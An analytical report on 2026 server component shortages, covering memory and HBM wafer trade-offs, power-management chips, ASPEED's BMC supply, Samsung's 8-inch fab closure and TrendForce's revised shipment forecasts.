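The Panasonic line costs roughly a hundredth of what Intel is spending in Ireland, so the shortage of board materials should be cheaper to fix than the shortage of processors, if the glass is available. But before server makers can switch to a new laminate, they have to build test boards and check that signals still arrive cleanly. A line announced in March 2026 was therefore unlikely to help much with that year's servers. It would also serve AI customers first, and general servers would benefit mainly if it freed older lines to make material for them.

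It is harder to judge how much the shortage of boards held back general servers. IDC's June report, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), says leading server brands complained of shortages of memory, flash, processors and hard disks, but not boards. This may be because many brands buy server boards already assembled, so a shortage of bare boards affects their contractors first. The board shortage lasted through the end of the year, and in November Canon was still losing sales of medical equipment because of it.

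### Memory and flash

Only processors appear on both IDC's list and the list of scarce parts in TrendForce's April release. TrendForce left out memory, even though IDC thought memory and flash were limiting shipments of general servers the most. TrendForce may already have allowed for the memory shortage, since it was widely known well before April.

Server memory and the HBM beside an AI accelerator are both DRAM, made on the same kind of wafer. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking eight or more dies and connecting them with vertical copper wires. The wires take up room, so each die is larger than an ordinary one with the same capacity. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can spoil the rest. In 2024, Micron told investors that HBM3E, then the newest type, needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 for the same number of bits.

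Because of this ratio, making more HBM causes an unusually large loss of ordinary memory. A plant that runs 100 wafers a week might use 80 for ordinary memory and 20 for HBM. If an ordinary wafer yields three units of memory and an HBM wafer yields one, the plant makes 240 units of ordinary memory and 20 of HBM. To double its HBM output, it has to move 20 more wafers to HBM, which adds 20 units of HBM but cuts ordinary memory by 60 units, or 25%, to 180.

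AI servers also contain ordinary memory for their processors, so their builders compete with builders of general servers for the remaining supply. Tom's Hardware repeated a claim that data centers would consume 70% of all memory chips in 2026 and linked it to HBM, but gave no source for the number. Even if the figure is right, it covers both AI and general servers, so it doesn't show how much memory general servers get.

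Memory prices rose far more than processor prices. Large buyers usually negotiate contract prices every quarter. TrendForce first forecast that contract prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before. It later raised this to 90–95%, according to a TrendForce news item. It also raised its forecast for flash from 33–38% to 55–60%.

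If a general server costs $10,000 to build and $3,000 of that is memory, a 90–95% increase in memory prices adds about $2,800. If the same server has two $1,000 processors, a 20% increase in their price adds $400. Some Chinese dealers cut back on selling processors early in the year and sold memory instead, because it was much more profitable.

Flash has its own production lines, so HBM doesn't take its wafers directly. TrendForce blamed demand from AI and data centers for the shortages of both. A shortage of hard disks may also have added some demand for flash, because buyers who can't get enough disks can often store the same data on flash drives at a higher price.

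Big customers responded by signing longer contracts. Reuters reported in July that AI-driven shortages had pushed memory buyers into long-term supply agreements, and that Intel and AMD were making similar deals for server processors in China. The processor deals usually ran for a year, though some ran for two or more. They guaranteed customers a fixed quantity but did not fix the price, so the chipmakers would still benefit from any further price increases.

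Contracts like these shift the risk of a shortage to customers without them. If a supplier has promised 80 of an expected 100 units and then makes only 90, the customers with contracts still get 80. The others get 10 instead of 20, so a 10% shortfall in production halves their supply. A small server builder that buys quarter by quarter can therefore face a much worse shortage than the industry as a whole.

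New DRAM plants will take longer to ease the shortages than new flash or board-material lines, because the largest ones were still under construction when prices rose sharply. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start a new line at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028. In June, IDC forecast that server component supply would gradually return to normal through 2027 as new plants opened. Ubrani and Reith (2026), in *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*, were less optimistic about prices, which they expected to ease somewhat from 2028 but not return to 2025 levels.

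The shortage was getting worse for server builders by the middle of the year. In July, Inventec, a large maker of server boards, said that supply gaps would keep widening from the third quarter and could reduce shipments, according to Lee. In the autumn, Intel and AMD were still blaming expensive memory for falling PC sales. Intel expected the PC slump to last at least through the first half of 2027. The slump may bring server builders some relief before the new plants do, since memory makers can use wafers meant for PC memory to make server memory.

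## The forecast of 15 April 2026 and its arithmetic

TrendForce's subscribers heard about the problem before the public did. In the free summary of its 9 April *Server Market Bulletin*, TrendForce called component shortages "the key swing factor" for the shipment targets of contract makers (ODMs) such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. The full issue included revised 2026 growth rates for the ODMs, so TrendForce had probably worked out at least part of the cut by then.

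Six days later, TrendForce cut its public forecast to about 13%. The new figure was a forecast of what factories could deliver, which TrendForce said fell short of "underlying market demand".

### Steady demand and late parts

TrendForce described demand for general servers as "steady", although it had expected the market to grow quickly. It probably meant only that customers had not cut their orders. The longer lead times support this, since cancellations would have shortened them. Double ordering can also lengthen lead times, but the strong first-quarter shipments suggest that much of the demand was real.

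Some buyers may still have dropped some orders because of higher prices. A company that would buy 100 servers at last year's price may want only 80 once expensive memory raises the price. TrendForce did not estimate how many orders were lost this way.

The long lead times also help explain how TrendForce could cut a full-year forecast so sharply with more than eight months of the year left. A builder who ordered processors or boards on 15 April, at a lead time of nearly a year, would get them in the spring of 2027. Even power chips, whose lead time TrendForce expected to reach 35–40 weeks, would arrive between mid-December and late January. New orders could therefore do little to raise output of general servers in 2026, which depended mostly on parts that builders already had in stock or on order. Suppliers could still help by raising their yields or by giving general servers a larger share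 of their production.

TrendForce blamed the longer waits on suppliers putting AI products first. It explained how this happened with power chips and BMCs, but for boards and processors it gave only the lead times. The explanation fits boards fairly well but doesn't fit Intel's older Xeons well. Some of the shortfall would probably have happened even if suppliers had treated every customer equally.

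AI builders also needed parts unusually early in the year, so makers of general servers couldn't count on a quiet first half to stock up. In the 9 April bulletin, TrendForce expected AI server shipments to be split more evenly than usual between the two halves of 2026. Nvidia's GB systems, which include the GB300 racks, would lead the first half, and systems using its next-generation Rubin chips would ramp up in the third quarter.

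### A small delay to custom AI chips

TrendForce barely changed its forecast of about 28% growth in AI server shipments. The main change was to the expected share of AI servers with custom ASICs in 2026, which it lowered from 27.8% in January to about 27% in April. The January figure would have been the highest share since 2023.

The reason was the work of validating and tuning new chips, not a shortage of parts. Meta and Amazon Web Services needed time for this work, and TrendForce saw some risk that it would delay shipments. Validation means checking that a chip works reliably inside a real server, at different temperatures and under heavy loads, with the software it will run. Tuning means adjusting the chip's settings and software until it runs fast enough to be worth using. If engineers find a serious flaw in the silicon, the foundry has to make a corrected version, which takes months.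 A company that buys Nvidia's GPUs leaves much of this work to Nvidia.

Meta and Amazon both had a lot to validate. In mid-2025, TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* (2025) had forecast that shipments of Meta's MTIA chips would double by 2026 and that several versions of Amazon's Trainium v3 would enter mass production that year. Meta then became more ambitious, announcing in March 2026 that it planned to deploy four new generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026).

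TrendForce was blunter with its subscribers. In the 9 April summary, it treated Meta's delays as a fact and said they were increasing demand for GPUs. It now put the GPU share of AI servers at more than 70%, up slightly from 69.7% in January. The shift to GPUs may be why the overall AI forecast barely moved. If Meta buys 1,000 servers with GPUs because it can't get 1,000 with its own chips, the number of AI servers stays the same.

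TrendForce slightly lowered the share of AI servers it expected to use ASICs, from 27.8% to about 27%. It still expected ASIC servers to grow faster than GPU servers.

### Back to January's number

Anyone still planning around TrendForce's January forecast of 12.8% had no need to change their plans after the cut. News coverage, however, mostly repeated TrendForce's comparison with the higher forecast, so readers could easily conclude that the firm had become much more pessimistic since the start of the year. For example, Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026), a report on an electronics trade site, gave the earlier expectation as close to 20% and left out the January figure.

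In January, TrendForce forecast that server shipments would grow 12.8% because demand was rising. Its April forecast was nearly the same, at 13%, but it now described that figure as the most that the supply of parts would allow. If both descriptions are right, customers wanted far more servers in April than TrendForce had expected in January, but would get about the same number.

The cut is also harder to interpret because memory isn't on TrendForce's list of scarce parts. If TrendForce had already allowed for scarce memory when it forecast growth of nearly 20%, the cut reflects only the additional damage from shortages of PCBs, processors, power chips and BMCs, and shortages as a whole were reducing growth by more than seven percentage points. Ending those four shortages might then have brought growth back only to 20%, because builders would have run out of memory. If TrendForce had not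 allowed for scarce memory, its new forecast was probably too high. It isn't clear from the public release whether TrendForce had made that allowance.

### General servers took nearly all of the cut

TrendForce did not publish separate growth rates for general servers, so their loss has to be estimated from the AI share of shipments, which TrendForce expected in October 2025 to be 17% in 2026. If total shipments rise from 100 in 2025 to 113 in 2026 and AI servers grow 28%, AI servers go from 15.0 to 19.2 and general servers from 85.0 to 93.8. With a total of 120 and the same number of AI servers, general servers would have reached 100.8. The cut therefore removed about 7% of the general servers TrendForce had expected for 2026, and 44% of their expected growth.

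The least certain input is the 17%. TrendForce made that forecast before it raised its estimate of AI server growth, and did not repeat it in April. The 17% does fit an older forecast. In January 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected AI servers to exceed 15% of that year's shipments, and the calculation above gives 15.0%.

But the 17% share is hard to reconcile with the 9 April bulletin, in which TrendForce expected AI server shipments to exceed two million in 2026. By TrendForce's count, 17% of the year's servers would be almost three million, while two million would be a little under 12%. Either TrendForce used "exceeding two million" very loosely or it was counting a narrower group of machines. TrendForce had forecast a similar share, 12.1%, for 2024 in DRAMeXchange's *Global Server Shipments Expected to Increase by 2.05% in 2024* (2024).

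Other trackers count far more machines as AI servers. The Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC), a Taiwanese research organization, forecast 4.6 million AI servers out of 16.6 million servers in total for 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026). AI servers would therefore make up 28% of the total.

Fortunately, the choice hardly matters here. The table repeats the calculation for all three shares, keeping AI growth at 28% and the number of AI servers the same in both forecasts:

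| AI share of 2026 shipments | General server growth if the total grows 13% | General server growth if the total grows 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 19% |
| 17% | 10% | 19% |
| 28% | 8% | 17% |

In each row, the cut takes eight or nine points off the growth of general servers.

Keeping the number of AI servers the same is also an assumption, since TrendForce could have given subscribers a higher AI forecast between January and April. But because AI servers have only a 17% share of the total, they would have had to grow about 75% instead of 28% to add seven points to total growth. TrendForce published no figure close to 75% around that time.

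TrendForce's subscribers can check the answer. Its 23 April bulletin contains quarterly figures for AI servers and for all servers from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, and subtracting the AI servers from the total gives the number of general servers. The free summary omits these figures. The full forecasting model is not public either, so outsiders can't see how much TrendForce thought each component shortage would reduce shipments.

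### About a million servers

Turning the percentages into a number of servers requires a total for 2025, which TrendForce did not give in April. There are several ways to estimate it:

- **From TrendForce's own figures.** TrendForce counted 14.6 million servers in 2024 and, in mid-2025, expected growth of about 5% that year. That gives 15.3 million for 2025, and seven points of growth would be 1.07 million servers.
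- **From DIGITIMES's count.** Hsiao (2026), in *Global server market, 4Q 2025*, put 2025 shipments at 15.6 million, which makes the difference 1.09 million.
- **From DIGITIMES's forecast.** In May, Hsiao forecast growth of 19.2% to nearly 20 million servers in 2026. Working backwards gives about 16.7 million for 2025 and a difference of 1.17 million.

The two DIGITIMES estimates can't both be right, and the count of 15.6 million is more reliable. Growth of 19.2% from that count gives 18.6 million servers in 2026, which Hsiao apparently rounded up generously. A later forecast also supports the count. DIGITIMES's *4Q26伺服器出貨續強 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角* (2026), published in November, forecast 4.89 million servers for the fourth quarter, up 5.5% from the third, which it called the fastest quarterly growth of the year. If shipments rose in every quarter, the total for 2026 would be between 18.1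 million and 18.8 million.

The best estimate is therefore that TrendForce cut about 1.1 million servers from its forecast. Its rounding creates more uncertainty than the choice of base. If "approaching 20%" meant 19%, the cut was six percentage points, or a little over 900,000 servers.

These servers were missing only relative to the higher forecast. The shortage slowed growth in general server shipments, but with 15.6 million servers in 2025, growth of 13% and an AI share of 17% in 2026, there would still be about 1.4 million more general servers than the year before.

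Customers may have needed more or fewer than the estimated 1.1 million additional machines. TrendForce's higher forecast may have overestimated demand or counted some duplicate orders. It may also have been too low, if customers wanted more than 20% growth and TrendForce had already allowed for some shortages.

### Demand carried into 2027

TrendForce expected unmet demand to carry over into 2027, as suppliers added capacity and parts gradually became easier to get. In the 23 April bulletin, it repeated this expectation and described the deferred demand as a source of growth over several years.

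Factories would need many more parts to catch up with demand. Suppose customers want 120 servers in 2026 and factories deliver 113, leaving a backlog of 7 at the end of the year. If customers want another 132 in 2027, 10% more than in 2026, factories have to deliver 139 to clear the backlog. That is 23% more than they delivered in 2026. Even keeping the backlog at 7 would require delivering 132, or 17% more than in 2026.

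Some of the queue would disappear without being filled. A cloud company that keeps its old machines for another year will probably still replace them in 2027. But a business that needed servers for a 2026 project may have rented computing power instead, and builders will cancel duplicate orders once parts start to arrive.

MIC's September forecasts imply that shipments of non-AI servers would grow about 13% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, without a surge. MIC may have expected little demand to carry over, or it may have expected parts to remain scarce.

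Some of the demand TrendForce had assigned to 2027 may also have been met earlier. By 4 June, TrendForce had again raised its forecast for total 2026 shipments, and in August it raised AI server growth to 31%, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

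## Power chips and management chips, the shortages that worsened in spring 2026

By April 2026, server builders had been waiting months for processors and circuit boards. TrendForce reported that month that two much cheaper parts were also in short supply, power-management chips (PMICs) and baseboard management controllers (BMCs). It said BMC lead times had already risen from 11–16 weeks to 21–26, and it expected PMIC lead times to rise from 21–26 weeks to 35–40. One of the causes it gave for the expected PMIC increase, the closure of a Samsung factory, was still months away.

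A sudden jump in lead times hurts builders with little stock most. A builder that has always ordered BMCs 16 weeks ahead and is then quoted 26 weeks faces ten weeks without deliveries, even if the supplier delivers on schedule from then on. It needs ten weeks' worth of BMCs in stock to cover the gap. If the lead time for PMICs rose from 26 weeks to 40, it would need 14 weeks' worth.

### From the wall to one volt

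A general server's power supply converts the building's alternating current, usually at 200 volts or more, to 12-volt direct current. AI racks often carry power at around 50 volts instead and step it down in stages. Both make the final conversion, to roughly one volt, on the circuit board beside the processor.

A circuit called a buck converter does this. A transistor connects and disconnects the 12-volt supply from a small coil several hundred thousand times a second. If the transistor is on for one-twelfth of the time, the output averages one volt, and the coil and some capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady supply. When the processor suddenly draws more current and its voltage starts to drop, a controller chip lengthens the pulses.

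The last step has to happen close to the processor because delivering power at low voltage takes a high current. Current is power divided by voltage, so an accelerator that uses 1,000 watts draws 83 amps at 12 volts but 1,000 amps at one volt. The heat lost in the copper grows with the square of the current. A path with a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm loses less than one watt at 83 amps and 100 watts at 1,000 amps.

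One small converter can't supply 1,000 amps, so engineers run many of them, called power stages, in parallel. At 50 amps per stage, the accelerator needs 20 and a 350-watt CPU needs seven. A general server with two of these CPUs therefore needs 14 power stages for its processors, while an AI server with the same two CPUs and eight accelerators needs 174.

If 15% of all servers were AI servers like this one, they would use 69% of the power stages. If AI server shipments then grew 28% and general server shipments 10%, AI servers would account for 86% of the extra demand. The real shares are lower, because many AI servers have fewer or smaller accelerators. But the example shows how AI servers can account for most of the demand for power chips even when they are a small share of all servers.

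AI servers also need higher power density (more watts from each square centimeter of board), and TrendForce said suppliers served them first for this reason. In June, Liu's *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages* (2026) reported that AI servers were changing the design of the voltage regulator too. Older controllers have few outputs, so engineers add "doubler" chips that split one control signal between two power stages. Newer controllers send each stage its own signal, which lets the regulator react faster. This change moves demand toward the newest controllers, which fewer suppliers are likely to have ready.

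General servers need power chips for more than their CPUs. For example, each module of DDR5, the current type of server memory, carries its own PMIC, so a server with 16 modules needs 16. TrendForce didn't specify which power chips were scarcest.

### Why power chips come from old factories

A power-management chip has three jobs, each suited to a different kind of transistor. Bipolar transistors provide an accurate reference voltage to measure the output against. CMOS transistors, the kind used in ordinary digital chips, handle timing and communication. DMOS transistors switch the higher voltages and currents. The Bipolar-CMOS-DMOS (BCD) process makes all three on one die, which saves space and lets the chip shut itself down quickly if it overheats. In the power stages that carry the most current, the switches are often separate power transistors, called MOSFETs, in the same package as a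 driver chip.

Shrinking transistors has greatly improved processors but does little for power chips. A transistor that has to block 12 volts or more needs a minimum distance between its terminals, and one that carries a large current needs a large area to keep its resistance low. Much BCD production therefore still uses processes with features of 130 nanometers or more. These processes date from when 8-inch (200 mm) wafers were standard, and manufacturers paid off most of the equipment long ago.

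Newer plants use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 8-inch wafers. A new 8-inch plant would need about the same land, cleanrooms and staff as a 12-inch one but get less than half as many chips from each wafer. Some companies add BCD capacity by installing the process in 12-inch plants.

Even expanding an existing 8-inch plant is slow. TrendForce News' *Global 8-Inch Wafer Market Tightens* (2026), a digest of press reports from January, cites the Chinese trade site ijiwei as reporting that new tools took more than 18 months to arrive. ijiwei also reported that nearly half of the 8-inch tools in China's plants were over ten years old, and that plants relied heavily on the second-hand market for steppers, which print the circuit patterns, and etchers, which carve them.

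The two largest foundries, TSMC and Samsung, were cutting 8-inch capacity. TSMC told customers that it would close Fab 5, an 8-inch plant, by the end of 2027, and offered to help them move to other plants or to 12-inch wafers. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026), published on 13 January, estimated that worldwide 8-inch capacity had fallen 0.3% in 2025 and would fall 2.4% in 2026. The Chinese foundry SMIC and Taiwan's Vanguard were adding some capacity, but not enough to make up for the cuts at TSMC and Samsung.

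A loss of 2.4% is too small to explain a 14-week increase in lead times. TrendForce also expected average utilization at 8-inch plants to rise from 75–80% in 2025 to 85–90% in 2026. At the midpoints of those ranges, the plants would process about 10% more wafers than in 2025, despite the closures. Power chips became scarce because orders rose faster than output.

Some of those orders came from PC and notebook makers, who feared that AI servers would squeeze them out and so bought power chips early. Their buying helped cause the shortage. Liu's sources said in June that power components were short because companies had spent three years running down their stocks, demand from AI was surging, and buyers were moving away from Chinese suppliers. China has a lot of 8-inch capacity, so buyers who avoid Chinese suppliers have to compete for the capacity elsewhere.

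An average utilization of 85–90% leaves some capacity idle, but not where buyers of power chips needed it. SMIC's 8-inch plants ran at 96% of capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, and those of Huahong, another Chinese foundry, ran at 109.5% of rated capacity the quarter before. DB HiTek, a Korean foundry specializing in power and display chips, was full. Samsung's lines ran at only about 70%.

### Samsung closes a factory

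Samsung's 8-inch foundry business had three plants, S6, S7 and S8, all in Giheung, South Korea. In January 2026, the Korean trade publication The Elec reported that Samsung would close S7 in the second half of the year and keep the other two (Han, 2026, *Samsung to close down one of its 8-inch foundry fabs*). According to TrendForce News, the closure would cut Samsung's 8-inch capacity from about 250,000 wafers a month to under 200,000.

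The reduction of more than 50,000 wafers a month equals more than a quarter of Huahong's 8-inch capacity. An 8-inch wafer holds about 3,000 chips of 10 square millimeters each, so the reduction removes room for about 150 million small power chips a month.

But Samsung's three plants were running at only 70% utilization, processing about 175,000 wafers a month, which S6 and S8 might be able to handle on their own. If so, closing S7 mainly removed spare capacity rather than output. The closure could still lengthen the wait for PMICs, because there was already little spare capacity outside China and because customers whose chips were made at S7 had to move them. TrendForce said the closure would further tighten the supply of PMICs for general servers, but did not estimate by how much.

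Accounts of Samsung's reasons differ slightly. Observers cited by TrendForce News thought the 8-inch lines were becoming uneconomical because two of their main products, image sensors and display driver chips, were moving to 12-inch wafers. According to 凤凰网's *三星8英寸晶圆代工2030年底全面关停* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later report in The Elec, the head of Samsung's foundry business said internally that the 8-inch business still made money but competed entirely on price. Samsung preferred to put its staff and investment into advanced 12-inch processes and memory.

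According to that later report, from 3 November, Samsung had told customers it would close all its 8-inch foundry lines by the end of 2030. The decision hurt small Korean chip designers most. *삼성 8인치 파운드리 철수에 팹리스 비상…전력·디스플레이 반도체 차질 우려* (이, 2026) described companies that had relied on Samsung for their PMICs and display chips and now had to rearrange their production. Korea's other 8-inch foundries, DB HiTek and SK keyfoundry, were nearly full.

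On 7 November, *Samsung reportedly sells 300 chipmaking tools to DB Group* (Wang, 2026) described S7 as already shut. Samsung had reportedly agreed to sell about 300 of its tools to DB Group, the parent company of DB HiTek. Some of the lost capacity, which DB HiTek needs, may therefore return under another owner. But moving, installing and testing chipmaking tools takes time, so the sale could not add to the chip supply for servers built in 2026.

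### Higher prices for 8-inch wafers

SMIC raised its prices for 8-inch BCD wafers by about 10% in late 2025. By January, some foundries had told customers to expect increases of 5–20% in 2026. TrendForce said these would apply to nearly all customers and processes, whereas the 2025 increases had affected only some. It doubted that foundries would get the full increases, because weak demand for consumer electronics and the rising cost of memory left many chip buyers with little money for higher wafer prices.

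These increases are trivial for a server builder. Suppose an 8-inch wafer costs $600 and yields 3,000 good chips. The processed silicon in each chip then costs 20 cents, and a 20% increase adds four cents. An extra four cents per chip also gives a foundry little reason to build a new 8-inch plant.

Liu (2026), in *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage*, reported in August that companies in the supply chain expected power and other analog chips to stay in short supply for years, with more than one further round of price increases. These companies benefit when customers believe the forecast and order early, so it deserves some caution.

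### What a BMC does

The BMC has its own processor, memory and network connection, and it runs on standby power, so it keeps working even if the rest of the server has crashed. It monitors temperatures and voltages, sets fan speeds, and logs faults. An operator in another country can use it to watch the server start up, reinstall its operating system, or restart it by cutting the power. On many boards the BMC also helps control the order in which other parts switch on, so the server won't start properly without it.

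A home computer can do without a BMC because its owner can press the power button. In a data center with 50,000 servers, if one in 500 freezes each day, 100 machines need restarting. Software can do that in minutes through the BMCs, but without them technicians would have to find each machine and restart it by hand. Data centers often have few people on site, so their owners won't accept servers they can't control remotely.

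The Taiwanese company ASPEED dominates the market, and the Taipei Times (2024) called it the world's biggest supplier of BMCs for servers. Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, is a smaller rival. ASPEED designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Its widely used AST2600 is made on a 28-nanometer process, and its newer AST2700 on a 12-nanometer one. Both processes are far behind those used for the most advanced processors but much newer than those used for typical power chips. Both also use 12-inch wafers, so the closure of 8-inch plants can't explain the shortage of BMCs.

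TrendForce blamed limited foundry capacity instead. The earlier lead time of 11–16 weeks is roughly how long it takes to make, package and test such a chip, so there was probably hardly any queue before. The increase to 21–26 weeks suggests a queue of about ten weeks.

### BMCs in AI racks

A general server normally has one BMC, but an AI rack has dozens because its graphics boards, network cards and switches can each have their own. Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* gives 87 BMCs for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the system before the GB300. Quartr's summary of a different ASPEED presentation gives up to 81 for an NVL72 rack. The count seems to be rising, as a May 2026 headline about Nuvoton, listed in DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC*, gives 120 per rack.

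Omdia expected 71,000 high-density AI racks in 2026. If each used 87 BMCs, like the NVL72, they would need roughly 6 million, compared with 14 million to 15 million for general servers. But the racks' demand would grow faster. Omdia's figures imply fewer than 30,000 such racks in 2025, so they would need at least 3.5 million more BMCs in 2026 than the year before. General servers would need only about 1.4 million more, one for each additional machine.

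The estimate is crude, since not every rack is an NVL72 and some of the controllers may come from ASPEED's rivals. But it fits ASPEED's projection, in one of its presentations, that AI servers would need more BMCs than general servers by 2030. It also means general servers could run short of BMCs while ASPEED was selling more chips than ever.

### ASPEED's year

ASPEED was selling more than ever, with revenue in the first half of 2026 over 60% higher than a year earlier. Its chairman, Chris Lin, was still disappointed, because shortages at ASPEED's own suppliers had kept it from meeting all its customers' demand, according to 卓 (2026), in *信驊董座林鴻明：Q4反映成本進行調漲！明年訂單超過今年營收*. This is the best evidence that the BMC shortage was real, because a supplier has more reason to exaggerate its orders than to tell investors that it failed to fill them.

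On 3 June, Lin said that ASPEED was limited mainly by its supply chain's capacity rather than by orders, according to Chen's *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity* (2026). Customers were already placing large orders for 2027 to secure supply. Lin also said that AI agents had raised demand for traditional servers more than expected and that ASPEED had brought in another packaging supplier, according to Washinmura's *ASPEED* (2026), a translated news agency report.

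In August, ASPEED signed its first long-term supply agreements with large customers, according to IT之家's *保量不保价* (2026), which cites Taiwan's Commercial Times. The contracts ran for one or two years and, like Intel's and AMD's deals in China, guaranteed the quantity but not the price. Customers also asked ASPEED to hold enough stock to protect their production from trouble elsewhere in the supply chain. These reserves make sense for each customer, but in the short run they leave fewer chips available for servers.

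By September, Lin was more optimistic. The bottlenecks were easing in the third and fourth quarters, and Lin expected a clearer improvement in the first quarter of 2027. ASPEED planned to raise its prices by at least 10% in the fourth quarter because its suppliers had raised theirs by as much. Its orders for 2027 already exceeded its expected revenue for 2026. Some of those orders may be duplicates or stockpiling, and the higher prices inflate their value.

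Aspeed's monthly revenue rose 6.7% in August, to NT$1.626 billion, but only 0.6% in September, to NT$1.636 billion ($51 million). In October, a headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Aspeed* still described supply, not demand, as the limit on BMC growth. One nearly flat month proves little, but it would be expected if Aspeed was selling everything it could get made.

If ASPEED's sales stayed at September's level for the rest of the year, its 2026 revenue would be a little over $500 million. Customers spent $122 billion on servers in the first quarter, according to IDC. ASPEED therefore takes in roughly a tenth of a cent for every dollar spent on servers, but many servers can't ship without its chips.

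It is less clear which of ASPEED's suppliers fell short. TrendForce pointed to the foundries, but ASPEED's public efforts to fix the problem mostly involved packaging and testing, the steps that turn a finished wafer into usable chips. After adding the packaging supplier, it signed a contract with ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, for capacity from 2027 through 2028, according to 三立新聞網's *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026). ASPEED does not appear to have publicly named wafers or substrates as the limit. Wafer supply and packaging may both have been tight, since a chip designer that gets more wafers still needs someone to package them.

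### Why builders couldn't simply switch

A different BMC has its contacts in different places, so it needs a new board. In spring 2026, a builder that switched BMCs to avoid a 26-week wait for its original chip could therefore have to wait 50 weeks for new boards, unless the board maker agreed to change an order it had already accepted.

Firmware, the software built into the chip, is another obstacle. A BMC's firmware has to work with every sensor, fan and power switch on the board, and much of it depends on the chip it runs on. Moving to another maker's chip means rewriting some of that code and testing it again. Security makes the work slower, because anyone who takes over a BMC can control the whole server. A cloud company also wants every BMC in its data centers to respond to the same commands in the same way. According to IT之家, customers find it hard to switch BMCs once they have chosen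 one, which leaves them heavily dependent on ASPEED.

Power chips are somewhat easier to replace. Some power stages have the same size and contacts as a competitor's, and a careful builder approves two or three in advance. If the builder hasn't approved the new part, engineers have to check how it behaves when a processor goes from idle to full load in a few millionths of a second. The current can jump by hundreds of amps, and the server can crash if the voltage dips too far. To prevent this, engineers may also need to change the coils and capacitors around the chip.

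Some buyers did switch. In July, Liu (2026) reported in *AI server PMIC demand drives spillover orders for Taiwan chip designers* that smaller Taiwanese designers were winning orders because of demand from AI servers. But if a new designer's PMICs come from the same crowded 8-inch plants, any extra capacity it gets is taken from the plants' other customers.

A chip designer also cannot easily move its product to a different foundry, because each foundry's BCD process has its own transistors and design rules. The designer has to adapt the circuit, order new masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern), run trial wafers and ask customers to approve the result. The Korean designers leaving Samsung faced the same work if they moved to 12-inch wafers, along with higher manufacturing costs.

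Switching is much easier with the next server model, because the board and firmware have to change anyway. *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that Nuvoton's BMC business would grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, partly because new customers, including cloud companies, were starting mass production. Some of them may have chosen Nuvoton because of the shortage, although designs that reach production in 2027 may well predate it.

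### Lead times later in 2026

No later public figure, in weeks, for either PMICs or BMCs has turned up. The nearest evidence for PMICs comes from similar parts:

| Reported in | Part | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | PMICs | 21–26 weeks, expected to reach 35–40 |
| June 2026 | Power components | more than 6 months |
| July 2026 | Some products from Analog Devices | 6 months |
| July 2026 | MOSFETs and diodes | 39 weeks, up from 26 |

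The figure for Analog Devices, a large American maker of power and other analog chips, comes from *Analog IC supply squeeze intensifies, ADI extends lead times* (Liu, 2026). For the last row, *AI server demand tightens power device supply* (Liu, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said rush orders had pushed standard lead times from 180 days to 270, almost exactly the increase TrendForce had predicted for PMICs. MOSFETs and diodes are simpler parts, but they also depend on crowded foundries and packaging plants, so TrendForce's forecast was at least plausible. Nothing suggests that power chips became easy to get before the end of the year.

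BMC supply probably improved somewhat, given Lin's remarks in September, but customers and ASPEED were still worried. On 2 December, DIGITIMES's *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (2026) reported that ASPEED was buying materials early and working more closely with suppliers to secure capacity.

It is much harder to say how many servers these two shortages delayed. In June, *General-purpose server demand exceeds expectations* (Lee, 2026) reported that component shortages had affected customers' purchases of general servers in the second quarter, but the article's summary names no parts. A month later, the headline of Lee's report on threats to third-quarter shipments named only memory and processors. IDC's June list of scarce parts also left out PMICs and BMCs. A builder whose memory shortage was larger than its shortage of PMICs or BMCs would have lost no extra output to either part.

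The evidence is stronger for BMCs, whose main supplier said it couldn't meet demand, than for PMICs, where it rests mostly on TrendForce. Other small parts look even less important for general servers. According to Wang (2026), in *AI server demand pushes high-end MLCC lead times toward 40 weeks*, lead times for some high-end capacitors for AI servers were approaching 40 weeks in August, but supplies of mainstream capacitors were fairly stable.

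## What happened to server shipments from May to December 2026

On 21 May, about five weeks after forecasting 13% growth, TrendForce told subscribers that demand was rising for both AI and general servers and that it had raised its growth forecast. It announced another increase on 4 June, and on 18 June it said it expected full-year growth "well above initial estimates". The shortages continued, however. DIGITIMES found that shipments fell short of its expectations in both the second and third quarters, and IDC still expected growth of only about 12% for the year.

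### TrendForce raises its forecast

TrendForce did not make its new growth rate public, and no later TrendForce figure for all servers has turned up. *AI Server / Data Center*, a list of TrendForce's reports, includes the headline "YoY Growth of Server Shipments Revised Up" but gives no number. The "initial estimates" could be January's 12.8% or April's 13%, but in either case TrendForce now expected growth clearly above 13%.

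In the 4 June summary, TrendForce attributed the upgrade to surging demand for AI servers. That demand can't explain much of an increase in the number of servers, because TrendForce still forecast AI server growth of just over 28%, about the same as in April. In August it raised that forecast to nearly 31%, Evertiq reported. If AI servers made up 15% of shipments in 2025, three more points of AI server growth would add less than half a point to growth in total shipments.

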